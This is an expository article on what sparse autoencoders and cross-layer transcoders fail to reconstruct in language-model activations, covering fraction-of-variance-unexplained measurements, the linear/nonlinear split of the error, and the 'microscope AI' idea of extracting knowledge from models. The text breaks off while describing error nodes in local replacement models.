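# What neural network decompositions leave unexplained, and how far that limits extracting knowledge from models

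## Decompositions, their remainder and the idea of learning from a model's insides

A decomposition of a neural network describes its internal activity as a combination of simpler parts, each of which a person can ideally read and name. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their answers, build decompositions because nobody designs those computations by hand. Training sets the network's weights, often billions of numbers, and developers see the resulting behavior but not what produces it. Every decomposition of a large language model so far has failed to capture part of the model's internal activity, called the unexplained remainder.

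A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model has a list of numbers for each token, called the activation. One can picture an activation as a point, or an arrow from the origin, in a space with one dimension for each number in the list.

In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, the layers communicate through a running sum called the residual stream. ("Residual" here does not refer to the unexplained remainder.) *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream at any point as the token's initial vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large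 ones, which is narrow for what it carries. One layer's block of neurons typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the dimensions by 100 to 1.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

Naming each neuron after the inputs that activate it often fails, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of input. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) cites a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The residual stream has no neurons to start from. Rotating its whole space and adjusting the weights to match would leave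 the network's behavior unchanged, so there is no reason to expect any single coordinate to mean anything.

Most work on decompositions starts from an explanation in *Toy Models of Superposition* by Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022). They suppose that a network represents each concept as a direction in activation space, so that an activation is a sum of directions, each multiplied by how strongly its concept is present. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number that fit grows exponentially with n if they only need to be nearly at right angles. In superposition, a network uses these additional directions to represent more concepts than there are dimensions. This causes interference, because when one concept is present, concepts with overlapping directions also appear faintly present.

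Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in a small network trained to compress five input quantities into two dimensions and then recover them. The quantities stood in for concepts and differed in importance. When all five were usually present, the network gave the two most important a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it represented four of them in two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five as the corners of a pentagon. Neighboring corners lie 72 degrees apart, and the cosine of 72 degrees is about 0.31, so a concept at full strength also registers at about 31% on each neighbor. The two far corners get negative readings, which the network's ReLU (a function that replaces negative numbers with zero) removes. The remaining false positives add little error if each concept is rarely present.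 *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), an account of deep learning theory, gives just two conditions for superposition, sparsity and some tolerance for interference, which makes rare concepts the natural candidates.

In such a network each neuron lies partly along many concept directions and responds to all of them. But neurons can also become polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues imagine a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive concepts, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for one concept, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favors a neuron that fires for two concepts.

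Researchers still dispute how far real language models resemble the pentagon. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a 2026 note from Anthropic, gives evidence from a trained one-layer transformer. The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" to the model's output favors "utions" as the next token, although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text. Such a connection can only make predictions worse. The note attributes it to compression through the residual stream, since nothing would have made the connection large if training could have set it independently.

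In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about neurons. He now thinks superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1, and that its late layers looked incoherent because of architectural problems and weak tools. With ordinary improvements to the architecture, and no change in model size or training data, he finds 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. He extends the claim to most neurons in models of up to trillions of parameters, and presents all of this as a working hypothesis. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) reports that Goodfire, Cammarata's company, pruned the weakest 92% of a model's neuron activations and raised its loss by only 2.9%, but notes that nobody outside the large laboratories can tell whether this result holds for models with unpublished architectures.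 Even if Cammarata is right about neurons, the residual stream still carries the output of many more neurons than it has dimensions, so interpreting the stream itself requires a different set of parts.

### The sparse autoencoder and its error

The most widely used tool for finding those parts is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small network trained to rebuild the activations of a larger one from a few active features. Each feature is a direction the SAE has learned, and ideally it stands for one concept. The full set of features is called the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on eight billion activations from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons and obtained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features.

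An SAE works in two steps. Write x for an activation with d entries. The encoder turns it into a much longer list of m feature strengths, nearly all of them zero:

h(x) = σ(W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc)

This list is the sparse code. The matrix W_enc and the offsets b are learned, and σ is a function that clears out weak entries. It may be a ReLU, or a rule that keeps the k largest entries and sets the others to zero. The decoder then multiplies each active feature's strength by that feature's direction, which is a column of the matrix W_dec, and adds up the results:

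SAE(x) = W_dec h(x) + b_dec

Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to minimize a loss with two terms:

loss = ‖x − SAE(x)‖² + S(h(x))

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is a penalty on activity in the sparse code. In the common version that Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, give, it is a constant α times the sum of the feature strengths. Without it, they note, the SAE could reproduce its input without separating anything. A large α gives a short list of active features and a poor copy, and a small α gives a good copy built from so many features at once that nobody can read it. (An SAE that keeps only the k largest entries needs no penalty, because the limit k does the same job.)

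Some of the error follows from this trade-off. Another common penalty adds a fixed amount λ to the loss for every active feature. Suppose a concept contributes a vector of length a to an activation, at right angles to everything else in it. A feature that restores this vector reduces the squared reconstruction error by a² and increases the penalty by λ, so activating it lowers the loss only if a² is greater than λ. Weaker contributions are left out of the reconstruction even if the dictionary has a perfect feature for them, and a concept without its own feature may be left out however strong it is.

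The encoder poses a further difficulty. Recovering a long sparse list exactly from a short dense one is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves the problem efficiently in general. The SAE's encoder makes a single quick pass instead. Bricken and colleagues chose such a weak method partly on purpose, because a stronger one might recover features that the model itself cannot use.

What remains after the subtraction is the reconstruction error. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, write it as

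SaeError(x) = x − SAE(x)

The remainder is a vector with as many dimensions as the activation, so researchers can study its direction as well as its length, or feed it back into the model. Transcoders, which approximate a layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing its activations, also leave errors, and circuit diagrams include these as error nodes.

The usual summary of the error is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is the average squared length of the error divided by the variance of the activations (their average squared distance from their mean). An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an SAE that always returned the mean activation would have an FVU of 1.

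An SAE can have a low FVU and still miss many concepts. Suppose an SAE has an FVU of 0.2, so it explains 80% of the variance, and it entirely misses a concept that accounts for 0.1% of the variance and varies independently of everything else. An otherwise identical SAE that captured the concept perfectly would have an FVU of 0.199, a difference too small to notice. An FVU of 0.2 could include 200 missing concepts of this size. Such a concept can still be strong when it appears. One that supplies a tenth of an activation's typical squared length whenever it appears, and appears in one token in a hundred, accounts for about 0.1% of the variance.

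FVU also depends on the text used to compute it, and a concept that never comes up in that text cannot affect the score. An SAE's training text can leave a related gap. The review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reports that SAEs trained on general pretraining text mostly lack a good feature for refusing harmful requests, whereas SAEs trained on chat-formatted text have one.

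Researchers use the phrase "dark matter" for different things that decompositions miss. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah uses it for features so rare in the data that a dictionary may never find them. Engels and colleagues use it for all the variance that an SAE leaves unexplained, whatever its source.

### Microscope AI

The remainder matters for checking a model for dangerous behavior, and also for a less familiar proposal to use models as scientific instruments. The best-known statement of that proposal is *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019), Evan Hubinger's summary of Olah's thinking, which Olah endorsed as largely accurate. People could train a predictive model on a large body of data, use interpretability tools to find out what it has learned, and act on those findings themselves, instead of building agents that act in the world. Olah called this microscope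 AI. In a comment on the post, he credited the term to Nick Cammarata, who now argues that neurons are readable, and traced much of the idea to Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen.

A microscope in this sense differs from an oracle, a system that people consult for its answers. Olah's example is Google Translate, which people ordinarily use as an oracle by entering text and getting a translation. A microscope would instead give them an interface to all the knowledge of language implicit in the network. Steven Byrnes, another commenter, finds microscopes attractive for safety because they do not model the consequences of their own outputs, which rules out manipulation. Hubinger reports that Olah doubted microscopes could compete with agents and placed most of his hopes for interpretability elsewhere, but thought they might suffice for a time if the leading group of developers were well ahead of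 the rest.

The original vision allowed almost no remainder. Olah compared full interpretation to decompiling a program. The resulting code might be as large as the Linux kernel, but it would be faithful to the network and people could understand it. When a reader asked what "faithful" meant, Olah's colleague Gabriel Goh gave the working definition that an interpretable network could replace the original with no effect on final accuracy. He added that the team was not interested in interpretable approximations, a category that includes an SAE with an FVU of 0.2.

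Daniel Filan, who later reviewed the post, was not convinced, citing Go as an example. Strong programs had already changed how people play, because players could study the programs' moves and their estimates of who was winning. But as far as he knew, players had learned only from these outputs, as they would from an oracle, and nobody had learned anything new about Go from the programs' internals.

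By 2025 the record was better. Sharkey and colleagues list extracting latent knowledge among the main goals of mechanistic interpretability, alongside monitoring, control and prediction, and treat microscope AI as a separate open problem. They judge that current methods already allow versions of it. In their leading example, researchers extracted novel chess concepts from AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, and taught them to top grandmasters. In another, researchers analysed an image network and found previously unknown features of cell shape that predict protein expression in immune cells. Neither result required a complete account of the network. The obstacle Sharkey and colleagues stress is that the work takes expertise in machine learning, interpretability and the subject itself, and few scientists have all three.

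That leaves two questions open. One is whether the most valuable knowledge is concentrated in the unexplained remainder. A dictionary that recovers only what people already know would be of little use for learning from a model, however low its FVU. There is some reason to worry. Olah expected models to develop clearer, more human-like concepts as they approached human performance and increasingly alien ones beyond it, which people could still learn with increasing effort. Elhage and colleagues similarly declined to define features as human-understandable properties because a protein-folding model might rely on some chemical structure that nobody yet recognizes. None of this shows that a decomposition would miss such a concept. An unfamiliar concept can be frequent and strong, in which case an SAE may well find it, although a person may struggle to name it.

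The other question is how complete a decomposition must be before people can learn from a model by studying it instead of deploying it. Sharkey and colleagues observe that this depends on the goal. Some goals need only a few features or one circuit, while others, such as showing that a model contains no dangerous mechanism, need an inventory of the whole model. Where knowledge extraction falls on that range now matters in practice, because the leading teams no longer put most of their effort into completeness. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to more pragmatic work. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar shift at Anthropic, where the team's main aim had been to understand models fully by decomposing them and is now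 safety work likely to be useful within 18 months. For some years, then, anyone who tries to learn from a model's insides will probably have to use a partial decomposition.

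## What the reconstruction error consists of

### How large the error is in current SAEs

Most SAEs released for open language models leave between 15 and 35% of the variance unexplained. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, computed the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) for 44 of them on Wikipedia text, and about three quarters fell in that range. This result excludes the single direction along which the activations vary most, because that direction can make the ordinary FVU nearly meaningless. They also report each FVU for the whole activation.

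The table gives examples from the middle layers of models by Google (Gemma), Meta (Llama) and Alibaba (Qwen). The Qwen SAEs are from the suite described in *Qwen-Scope* (2026). The Qwen figures exclude the 0.8% of tokens with the largest activations because the suite's developers also excluded extreme activations from training.

| Model and layer | Features in dictionary | Active features per token | FVU | Corrected FVU |
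|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 65,536 | 74 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 21 | 131,072 | 58 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Gemma 3 1B, layer 13 | 65,536 | 60 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16 | 131,072 | 35 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3 8B, layer 18 | 65,536 | 50 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3 8B, layer 18 | 65,536 | 100 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

These models are small by current standards. The Qwen-Scope suite covers models of up to 35 billion parameters, with dictionaries of about 32,000 to 128,000 features, of which 50 or 100 are active at a time, but Delisle and Tan tested only its SAEs for the 8B model. The best-known figure for a large commercial model dates from 2024. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that Anthropic trained three dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with 34 million features, and that each explained at least 65% of the variance, which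 is an FVU of at most 0.35.

Larger dictionaries and more active features both lower the error, but slowly. At layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B, a dictionary eight times larger lowers the corrected FVU from 0.28 to 0.23 when a little over 100 features are active. Nearly doubling the active features in the larger dictionary, from 58 to 110, has about the same effect. Adding more active features beyond that may help less. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that going from 80 to 160 active features had only a limited effect on the variance explained in Qwen3 1.7B.

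### Why the ordinary score can mislead

Delisle and Tan's correction deals with massive activations. A few tokens, often the first in a text, have enormous values in a few coordinates, and attention heads use these tokens as a default place to direct their attention. FVU averages squared lengths, so a handful of such tokens can supply nearly all of the variance, most of it along one direction. If that direction accounts for a share w of the variance, then

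FVU = w · FVU_dominant + (1 − w) · FVU_rest

SAEs usually reconstruct the dominant direction almost perfectly, so the total fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is about (1 − w) · FVU_rest, where w is the dominant direction's share of the variance and FVU_rest is the fraction unexplained outside that direction. In Qwen 2.5 7B, w is about 0.999. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for this model explain 99.96% of the total variance but miss 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

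Massive activations can also make an SAE look far worse than it is. One Qwen-Scope SAE at layer 7 of Qwen3 8B has an FVU of 1.02 over all tokens, which is worse than always returning the mean activation, but an FVU of 0.24 when the most extreme 0.8% of tokens are excluded. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) reports that in layers 6 to 15 of the same model, fewer than one in a thousand tokens account for essentially all of the reconstruction error.

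The length of the test texts also affects the ordinary FVU. For an SAE on the small model Pythia 160M, it rises from 0.02 to 0.12 when the texts grow from 128 to 2,049 tokens, because the first token then carries less weight. The corrected FVU changes only from 0.19 to 0.18. Comparing FVUs from two papers is therefore risky unless both treat the first token in the same way.

### A floor under larger dictionaries

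If the error were simply a matter of too few features, a large enough dictionary would remove it. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tested how the error changes with size in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), which included a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4. The best fit was a power law plus a constant. For a dictionary of m features,

error(m) = c + a · m^(−b)

The second term shrinks toward zero as the dictionary grows, while c stays where it is. Engels and colleagues fitted the same form to SAEs for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B with about 60 active features, and obtained

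FVU(m) = 0.186 + 2.708 · m^(−0.317)

This curve gives an FVU of 0.31 for 16,384 features, 0.25 for 131,072 and 0.22 for a million. With a billion features, the FVU would still be 0.19. Halving the part of the error that shrinks as features are added requires a dictionary about nine times as large.

The value for 131,072 features is well above the uncorrected 0.18 in the table for the neighboring layer and close to the corrected 0.27. A likely reason is that Engels and colleagues discard the first 200 tokens of every text, which removes most massive activations.

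The constant is an extrapolation, since nobody has trained a dictionary large enough to reach it. It also holds only for a fixed number of active features.

Gao and colleagues suggested that activations might contain a component with no sparse structure, like random noise. As a control, they trained SAEs on Gaussian noise with the same number of dimensions. The exponent b was about 0.04 for the noise, compared with 0.26 for activations from GPT-2 small, so a tenfold larger dictionary would reduce the shrinking part of the error by about 9% for noise and 45% for GPT-2. This suggests that a noise component in real activations would add an almost constant amount to the error as the dictionary grows, but the control does not show that real activations have such a component.

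### Predicting the error from the activation

Engels and colleagues studied the error vector itself. They ran 300 texts of 1,024 tokens each through Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Excluding the first 200 tokens of each text left about 247,000 activations per layer. For each of 329 SAEs, they fitted linear regressions to 150,000 of these activations and tested them on the other 97,000.

For each SAE, they first looked for one fixed vector a such that a · x comes as close as possible to ‖SaeError(x)‖², the squared size of the error. This prediction accounted for 70 to 95% of the variance (R²) for most SAEs, but less in the first and last few layers. Simpler predictors, such as the length of the activation or the model's loss on the token, did much worse.

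A linear probe can predict a vector's squared length if the vector is a sum of separate features. Suppose x is a sum of perpendicular unit vectors y_i, each either absent or present at a fixed strength s_i. The squared length of x is then the sum of s_i² over the features present. A probe whose weight vector a is the sum of all s_i · y_i predicts this exactly, because a · x equals the same sum. If the directions overlap or the strengths vary, the prediction is only approximate. The good fit suggests that the error consists largely of ordinary features that the SAE lacks.

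The next regression predicts the whole error vector. It finds the matrix B that minimizes the squared length of

SaeError(x) − B · x

averaged over the activations. (A constant offset is part of the fit too.) The vector B · x is the linear error, and whatever is left over is the nonlinear error. Missing features should mostly end up in the linear error. If an SAE has no feature for a concept whose direction y, of length 1, is at right angles to everything else, the error contains w · y whenever the concept is present with strength w. The matrix y yᵀ recovers exactly that vector from x, and B can combine such matrices for many missing concepts.

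Averaged over dimensions, the R² for the error vector ranged from 15 to 72%, depending on the SAE. It was lower for larger dictionaries and for SAEs with more active features, as expected if those SAEs miss fewer features. Engels and colleagues also checked whether B was only correcting for shrinkage, the tendency of SAEs to return vectors that are too short. Reconstructions from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's SAE suite for Gemma 2, are about 10% shorter than the originals. If B captured only shrinkage, the linear error would point in nearly the same direction as x, with a cosine close to 1, but the cosine was around 0.5.

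To measure what neither the SAE nor the linear map explains, they computed

FVU_nonlinear = 1 − R²(x, SAE(x) + B · x)

In the middle layers of both Gemma models, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew, provided the number of active features stayed the same. It fell when more features could be active. In the other layers examined, it also seemed to fall somewhat with dictionary size, although there were too few SAEs to be sure. The middle-layer pattern also held for individual tokens. In a sample of 100 tokens, larger dictionaries reduced the linear error but left the nonlinear error mostly unchanged.

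### Three parts of the error

If the nonlinear error stays constant as a dictionary grows, the features a larger dictionary adds must previously have been part of the linear error. Engels and colleagues used this reasoning to divide the total error for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B into three parts: absent features, which larger dictionaries would eventually capture; linear error that persists at any dictionary size; and nonlinear error.

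Their results give a rough breakdown of the error for an SAE with 16,384 features. The linear and nonlinear errors were about equal. On the fitted curve, the total error is 0.31 and the floor is 0.19, so the nonlinear error is about 0.16, the persistent linear error about 0.03 and the error from absent features about 0.12. With a million features, the error from absent features would fall to about 0.03, and most of the remaining error would be nonlinear.

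To explain these parts, they suggest a model of what activations contain:

x = Σ w_i y_i + Dense(x)

The sum runs over sparse features with directions y_i and strengths w_i. Dense(x) stands for anything that does not fit into a small number of directions, such as noise. An SAE with m features learns the m most common ones, but gets their strengths and directions slightly wrong. Its error is then

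SaeError(x) = Σ_{i>m} w_i y_i + Dense(x) + Introduced(x)

where the first term is the absent features and Introduced(x) is the difference between the true contribution of the learned features and the SAE's version of it. On their hypothesis, absent features and Dense(x) make up most of the linear error, and Introduced(x) makes up most of the nonlinear error.

They tested the hypothesis on artificial activations with known contents. They took an SAE's output, which is a sparse sum of known features, as a new activation and passed it back through the same SAE with some of the SAE's features switched off. They added noise to the input to imitate Dense(x) and to the output to imitate Introduced(x). Their estimates correlated with the true amounts at 0.98 for the dense part and 0.90 for the introduced part, and each estimate was nearly independent of the other kind of noise.

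A second artificial test exposed a weakness of the method. Each activation was the sum of about 100 directions, drawn from 100,000 random ones in a 4,000-dimensional space. To imitate an SAE, Engels and colleagues left out some of the directions, so the error consisted entirely of missing features. The linear map still failed to account for all of it, and failed most when an intermediate share of the directions was missing. This makes sense, because with 25 times as many directions as dimensions, no linear map can pick out the missing ones without interference from the rest. Real features may interfere with each other less than random ones do, and Engels and colleagues cite other work in which random vectors were a poor stand-in for activations. But superposition is the reason for using SAEs, so some of the error that counts as nonlinear in real models could be ordinary features that the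 dictionary lacks.

### Whether the linear and nonlinear errors really differ

Engels and colleagues ran several tests to see whether the division corresponds to anything in the model. In one, they repeated the prediction of squared length for each part separately. Across the 329 SAEs, the nonlinear error's length was notably harder to predict from x than the linear error's. If predictable length is a sign of missing features, the nonlinear error contains fewer of them than the linear error does.

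In another test, they trained a new SAE on each of the two errors, using about 100 million tokens for each. The errors came from an SAE with 16,384 features, for which the two were about the same size. The SAE trained on the nonlinear error left about 59% of the variance in that error unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear error. Its features were also harder to interpret. Llama 3.1 70B wrote a description of each feature from examples, then used only that description to predict where the feature would be active. It scored about 5 percentage points lower on features from the nonlinear error than on those from the linear error.

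These differences are all in the same direction, but they are small. The SAE trained on the nonlinear error still explained about 41% of its variance, and its features were only slightly less readable. The gap would probably be wider if the nonlinear error contained no features at all. The two parts also can't be distinguished by their effect on the model's output, since each raises the loss roughly in proportion to its size.

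The large SAEs also failed on mostly the same tokens as the small ones. Multiplying a small SAE's squared error on each token by a single constant predicted a larger SAE's error well, although the fit weakened as the difference in size grew. Adding the length of the small SAE's nonlinear error to the prediction reduced the unexplained part by up to 5%. The similarity between the errors fits the idea that one component of the error varies from token to token but stays constant as the dictionary grows.

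O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, repeated the split with SAEs trained on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers, again at layer 20 of the two Gemma 2 models. The explained variance was about 15 to 20% higher than for Gemma Scope SAEs with similar numbers of active features, and a larger share of the remaining error was nonlinear. The account of absent features predicts this, because medical text involves fewer concepts than the whole web, so a dictionary of the same size should miss fewer of them.

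O'Neill and colleagues go further and conclude that SAEs of reasonable size can learn all the features a domain requires. The split cannot establish that, because missing features that overlap with others can look nonlinear. For Gemma 2 9B, they changed the number of active features along with the dictionary size, so their study does not retest the constant. Nobody seems to have repeated that part of the work on the newer suites for Gemma 3 and Qwen3.

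### Attempts to reduce the error

The SAE's encoder is an obvious possible source of the nonlinear part, because it has to choose the active features in a single pass. Lewis Smith (2024) studied the encoder and dictionary separately in *Replacing SAE Encoders with Inference-Time Optimisation*. He kept a trained dictionary, discarded the encoder, and searched for a good sparse combination of features for each activation. The search uses gradient pursuit, a greedy algorithm that adds features one at a time and readjusts their strengths as it goes.

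On a one-layer model, this search generally gave noticeably better reconstructions than the original encoders at the same sparsity. The same search did very poorly with a random dictionary, so the learned directions clearly matter. Smith found that the best dictionary came from an SAE with about 99 active features, even when the search was allowed far fewer. Training with a strict limit on active features may therefore produce worse directions as well as worse reconstructions.

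Engels and colleagues applied gradient pursuit to the SAEs for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, keeping the number of active features the same. Total FVU fell by 3 to 5%, but the nonlinear error hardly changed. They suggest that the search mainly corrects easy errors such as shrinkage, which the linear map could already predict. This result counts against the simplest version of their hypothesis, because if the nonlinear error came mostly from the encoder computing poor feature activations, better activations should have reduced it. Gradient pursuit does not guarantee the best combination of features, so the encoder may still contribute, but the result makes the dictionary and the limit on active features more likely sources of the error.

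More recent work suggests that older SAEs had much more to gain from better encoders. In *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, Yin, Townsend and colleagues (2026) replaced the encoder's fixed function σ with one that has 20 trainable parameters, then trained the whole SAE a little further at the same sparsity. For SAEs with a plain ReLU, the squared error fell by 75% in Pythia 160M and 69% in Gemma 2 2B, but by only 3% in GPT-2 small. A control in Pythia 160M showed that most of the gain came from the new function rather than the extra training.

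Newer SAEs either keep a fixed number of features or use JumpReLU, which sets a feature to zero below a learned threshold and leaves it unchanged above it. The reduction for these SAEs was only 0.9 to 13.3% in the main comparisons. Much of the error in early SAEs apparently came from the encoder, and newer designs have removed most of that part. Yin and colleagues did not measure the nonlinear part of the error separately.

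Engels and colleagues also tried to predict the error from earlier parts of the model. An activation in the residual stream is the sum of the previous layer's activation and the outputs of the attention and MLP (neuron) blocks, so they used SAE reconstructions of those terms as predictors. These predicted 4 to 14% of the nonlinear error and 6 to 10% of the total error. The output of the SAE for the activation itself predicted half of the nonlinear error, but they point out that this is partly expected, because the nonlinear error is by definition partly a function of that output.

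### What could explain the constant part

Part of the reconstruction error may consist of dense features, which are active on most tokens. The limit on how many features can be active at once discourages SAEs from learning them, since each takes up one of those few places on nearly every token. SAEs learn some anyway. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) shows that many of these correspond to something in the model, though researchers had suspected for years that they were accidents of training. They tend to come in pairs that point in opposite directions along one line in activation space. When Sun, Stolfo and colleagues removed the space that these pairs cover and retrained the SAE, few new dense features appeared. If the training procedure alone produced them, it should have produced more. Some dense features track a token's position in the text,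 and others track its part of speech or the uncertainty of the next prediction.

This shows that residual streams carry dense signals, but these signals are in the reconstruction, where researchers can study them. A dense component would be inaccessible only if it were spread over very many directions. Delisle and Tan provide some evidence about simpler cases. They gave the SAE a separate channel for the dominant direction, so it no longer needed sparse features to represent that direction. The corrected error fell by 34% in Qwen 2.5 7B, where massive activations are extreme, but by less than 5% in the other models they tested. A single dense direction therefore explains little of the error in most models. In the breakdown by Engels and colleagues, a dense component would appear mainly as persistent linear error, which was only about 0.03 of the variance.

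Another possibility is that some concepts do not correspond to single directions. In earlier work, Engels and other colleagues found circular representations in the language models Mistral and Llama, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cites a model that represents a character count along a curve. An SAE could approximate a circular quantity, such as the time of day, by covering the circle with evenly spaced directions and activating the nearest one. With eight directions, the SAE misses about 5% of the quantity's variance. With 16 it misses 1.3%, and with 32 about 0.3%. Each doubling cuts the error to roughly a quarter, so although this approach wastes features, adding more keeps reducing the error.

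The error falls more slowly for shapes with more dimensions. If a representation varies in D independent ways, the squared error from covering it with n directions falls roughly as n^(−2/D). For D = 20, doubling the dictionary would remove only about 7% of that error, and a decline that slow could look constant over the range of sizes that researchers have tested. We don't know whether language models have many representations of this kind. Recurrent networks trained on artificial tasks can also have "onion-like" representations, which no small set of directions captures, but no one has shown the same for the residual stream of a large language model.

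The remaining explanation is that the SAE itself creates the error. For example, Delisle and Tan report that in several models the SAE rebuilds the dominant direction from dozens of features that point only partly along it and whose other components have to cancel out. On tokens with massive activations, this takes up about 63 of the 64 features that can be active at once. A second training run builds the same direction from different features. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 features whose removal does the most damage have no close match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. Many of the features that seem most important are thus products of the SAE's training.

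A more general cause could be the limit on active features, which makes an SAE leave out weak contributions even from concepts that it has features for. Which contributions it drops depends on what else is present, and a linear map cannot reproduce that selection, so this error would be nonlinear. It would shrink if more features could be active, but a larger dictionary, a better search or a better encoder could not eliminate it on their own. The measurements in Gemma 2 fit this explanation, whereas noise in the activations does not obviously explain the size of the nonlinear part. No experiment has isolated this cause, and when features overlap, some of the nonlinear error may still come from concepts that the dictionary lacks.

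If the SAE creates most of the constant part of the error, that part consists largely of concepts that are already in the dictionary but are left out or distorted on particular tokens. Someone looking for unfamiliar knowledge could still find those concepts by reading the dictionary. If the constant part consists of high-dimensional shapes, it may contain knowledge that no list of single directions would make readable. The absent features are separate from the constant part, and a larger dictionary could recover them.

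## Replacement models and their error nodes

An SAE's dictionary describes what a layer represents, but not how the model computed it or how later layers use it. To learn how a model reaches an answer, researchers need to connect features into a chain of steps. MLP blocks make this difficult because an SAE feature before an MLP can affect one after it through a great many of the MLP's neurons at once, and the strength of the effect changes from input to input, depending on which neurons are active.

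A transcoder avoids this problem by imitating the block. It takes the same input as the MLP, turns it into a short list of active features and predicts the MLP's output from them. Like an SAE, it has a reconstruction error, the part of the MLP's output that it fails to predict. If an SAE rebuilds activations well from readable features, it is a valid account of what those activations contain. But a transcoder can produce the right outputs by a method that the model does not use, and its reconstruction error does not reveal this. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, writes that he underestimated this risk when the field moved from SAEs to transcoders.

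### Building the replacement model

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each of its features takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If x^ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ for one token, the feature strengths at that layer are

a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

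and the predicted MLP output is a sum over the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

ŷ^ℓ = W_dec^(1→ℓ) a^1 + W_dec^(2→ℓ) a^2 + … + W_dec^(ℓ→ℓ) a^ℓ

Each feature has a separate decoder vector for every layer it writes to. Training minimizes the squared error ‖ŷ^ℓ − y^ℓ‖², where y^ℓ is the true MLP output, summed over all layers. It also adds a penalty for each active feature i:

λ · tanh(c · ‖W_dec,i‖ · a_i)

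Here W_dec,i is the feature's decoder vectors joined into one vector, and λ and c are constants. Because tanh levels off at 1, the penalty for a strongly active feature is only slightly larger than for a moderately active one.

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models. The largest CLT for the research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%. These errors are for MLP outputs, so they can't be compared with the FVUs of SAEs trained on the residual stream.

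The replacement model is the original model with every MLP output swapped for the CLT's prediction, while attention works as before. This is a much harder test than reconstructing one layer, because the features at later layers receive a residual stream that already contains the errors of earlier layers, and the CLT was not trained on such inputs. For the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts. The test used only difficult prompts, on which the original's top prediction was correct but had a probability below 80%. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* gives a token accuracy of 59% for a CLT with about 590,000 features on GPT-2 small.

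An average error of about a ninth per layer is therefore enough to change half of the answers on difficult tokens. Gabriel Goh's standard for a faithful interpretation is that it could replace the network with no effect on accuracy, and replacement models are still far from meeting it.

### How error nodes make the outputs match

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model that gives exactly the same output as the original. They first run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. They also record the numbers by which the model rescales the residual stream before each block. In the local replacement model, all of these stay fixed at their recorded values. Finally, they compute the error at each layer and token,

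e^ℓ = y^ℓ − ŷ^ℓ

and add it back as a constant. The MLP output becomes ŷ^ℓ + e^ℓ, which is just y^ℓ, so every later activation is also the same as in the original.

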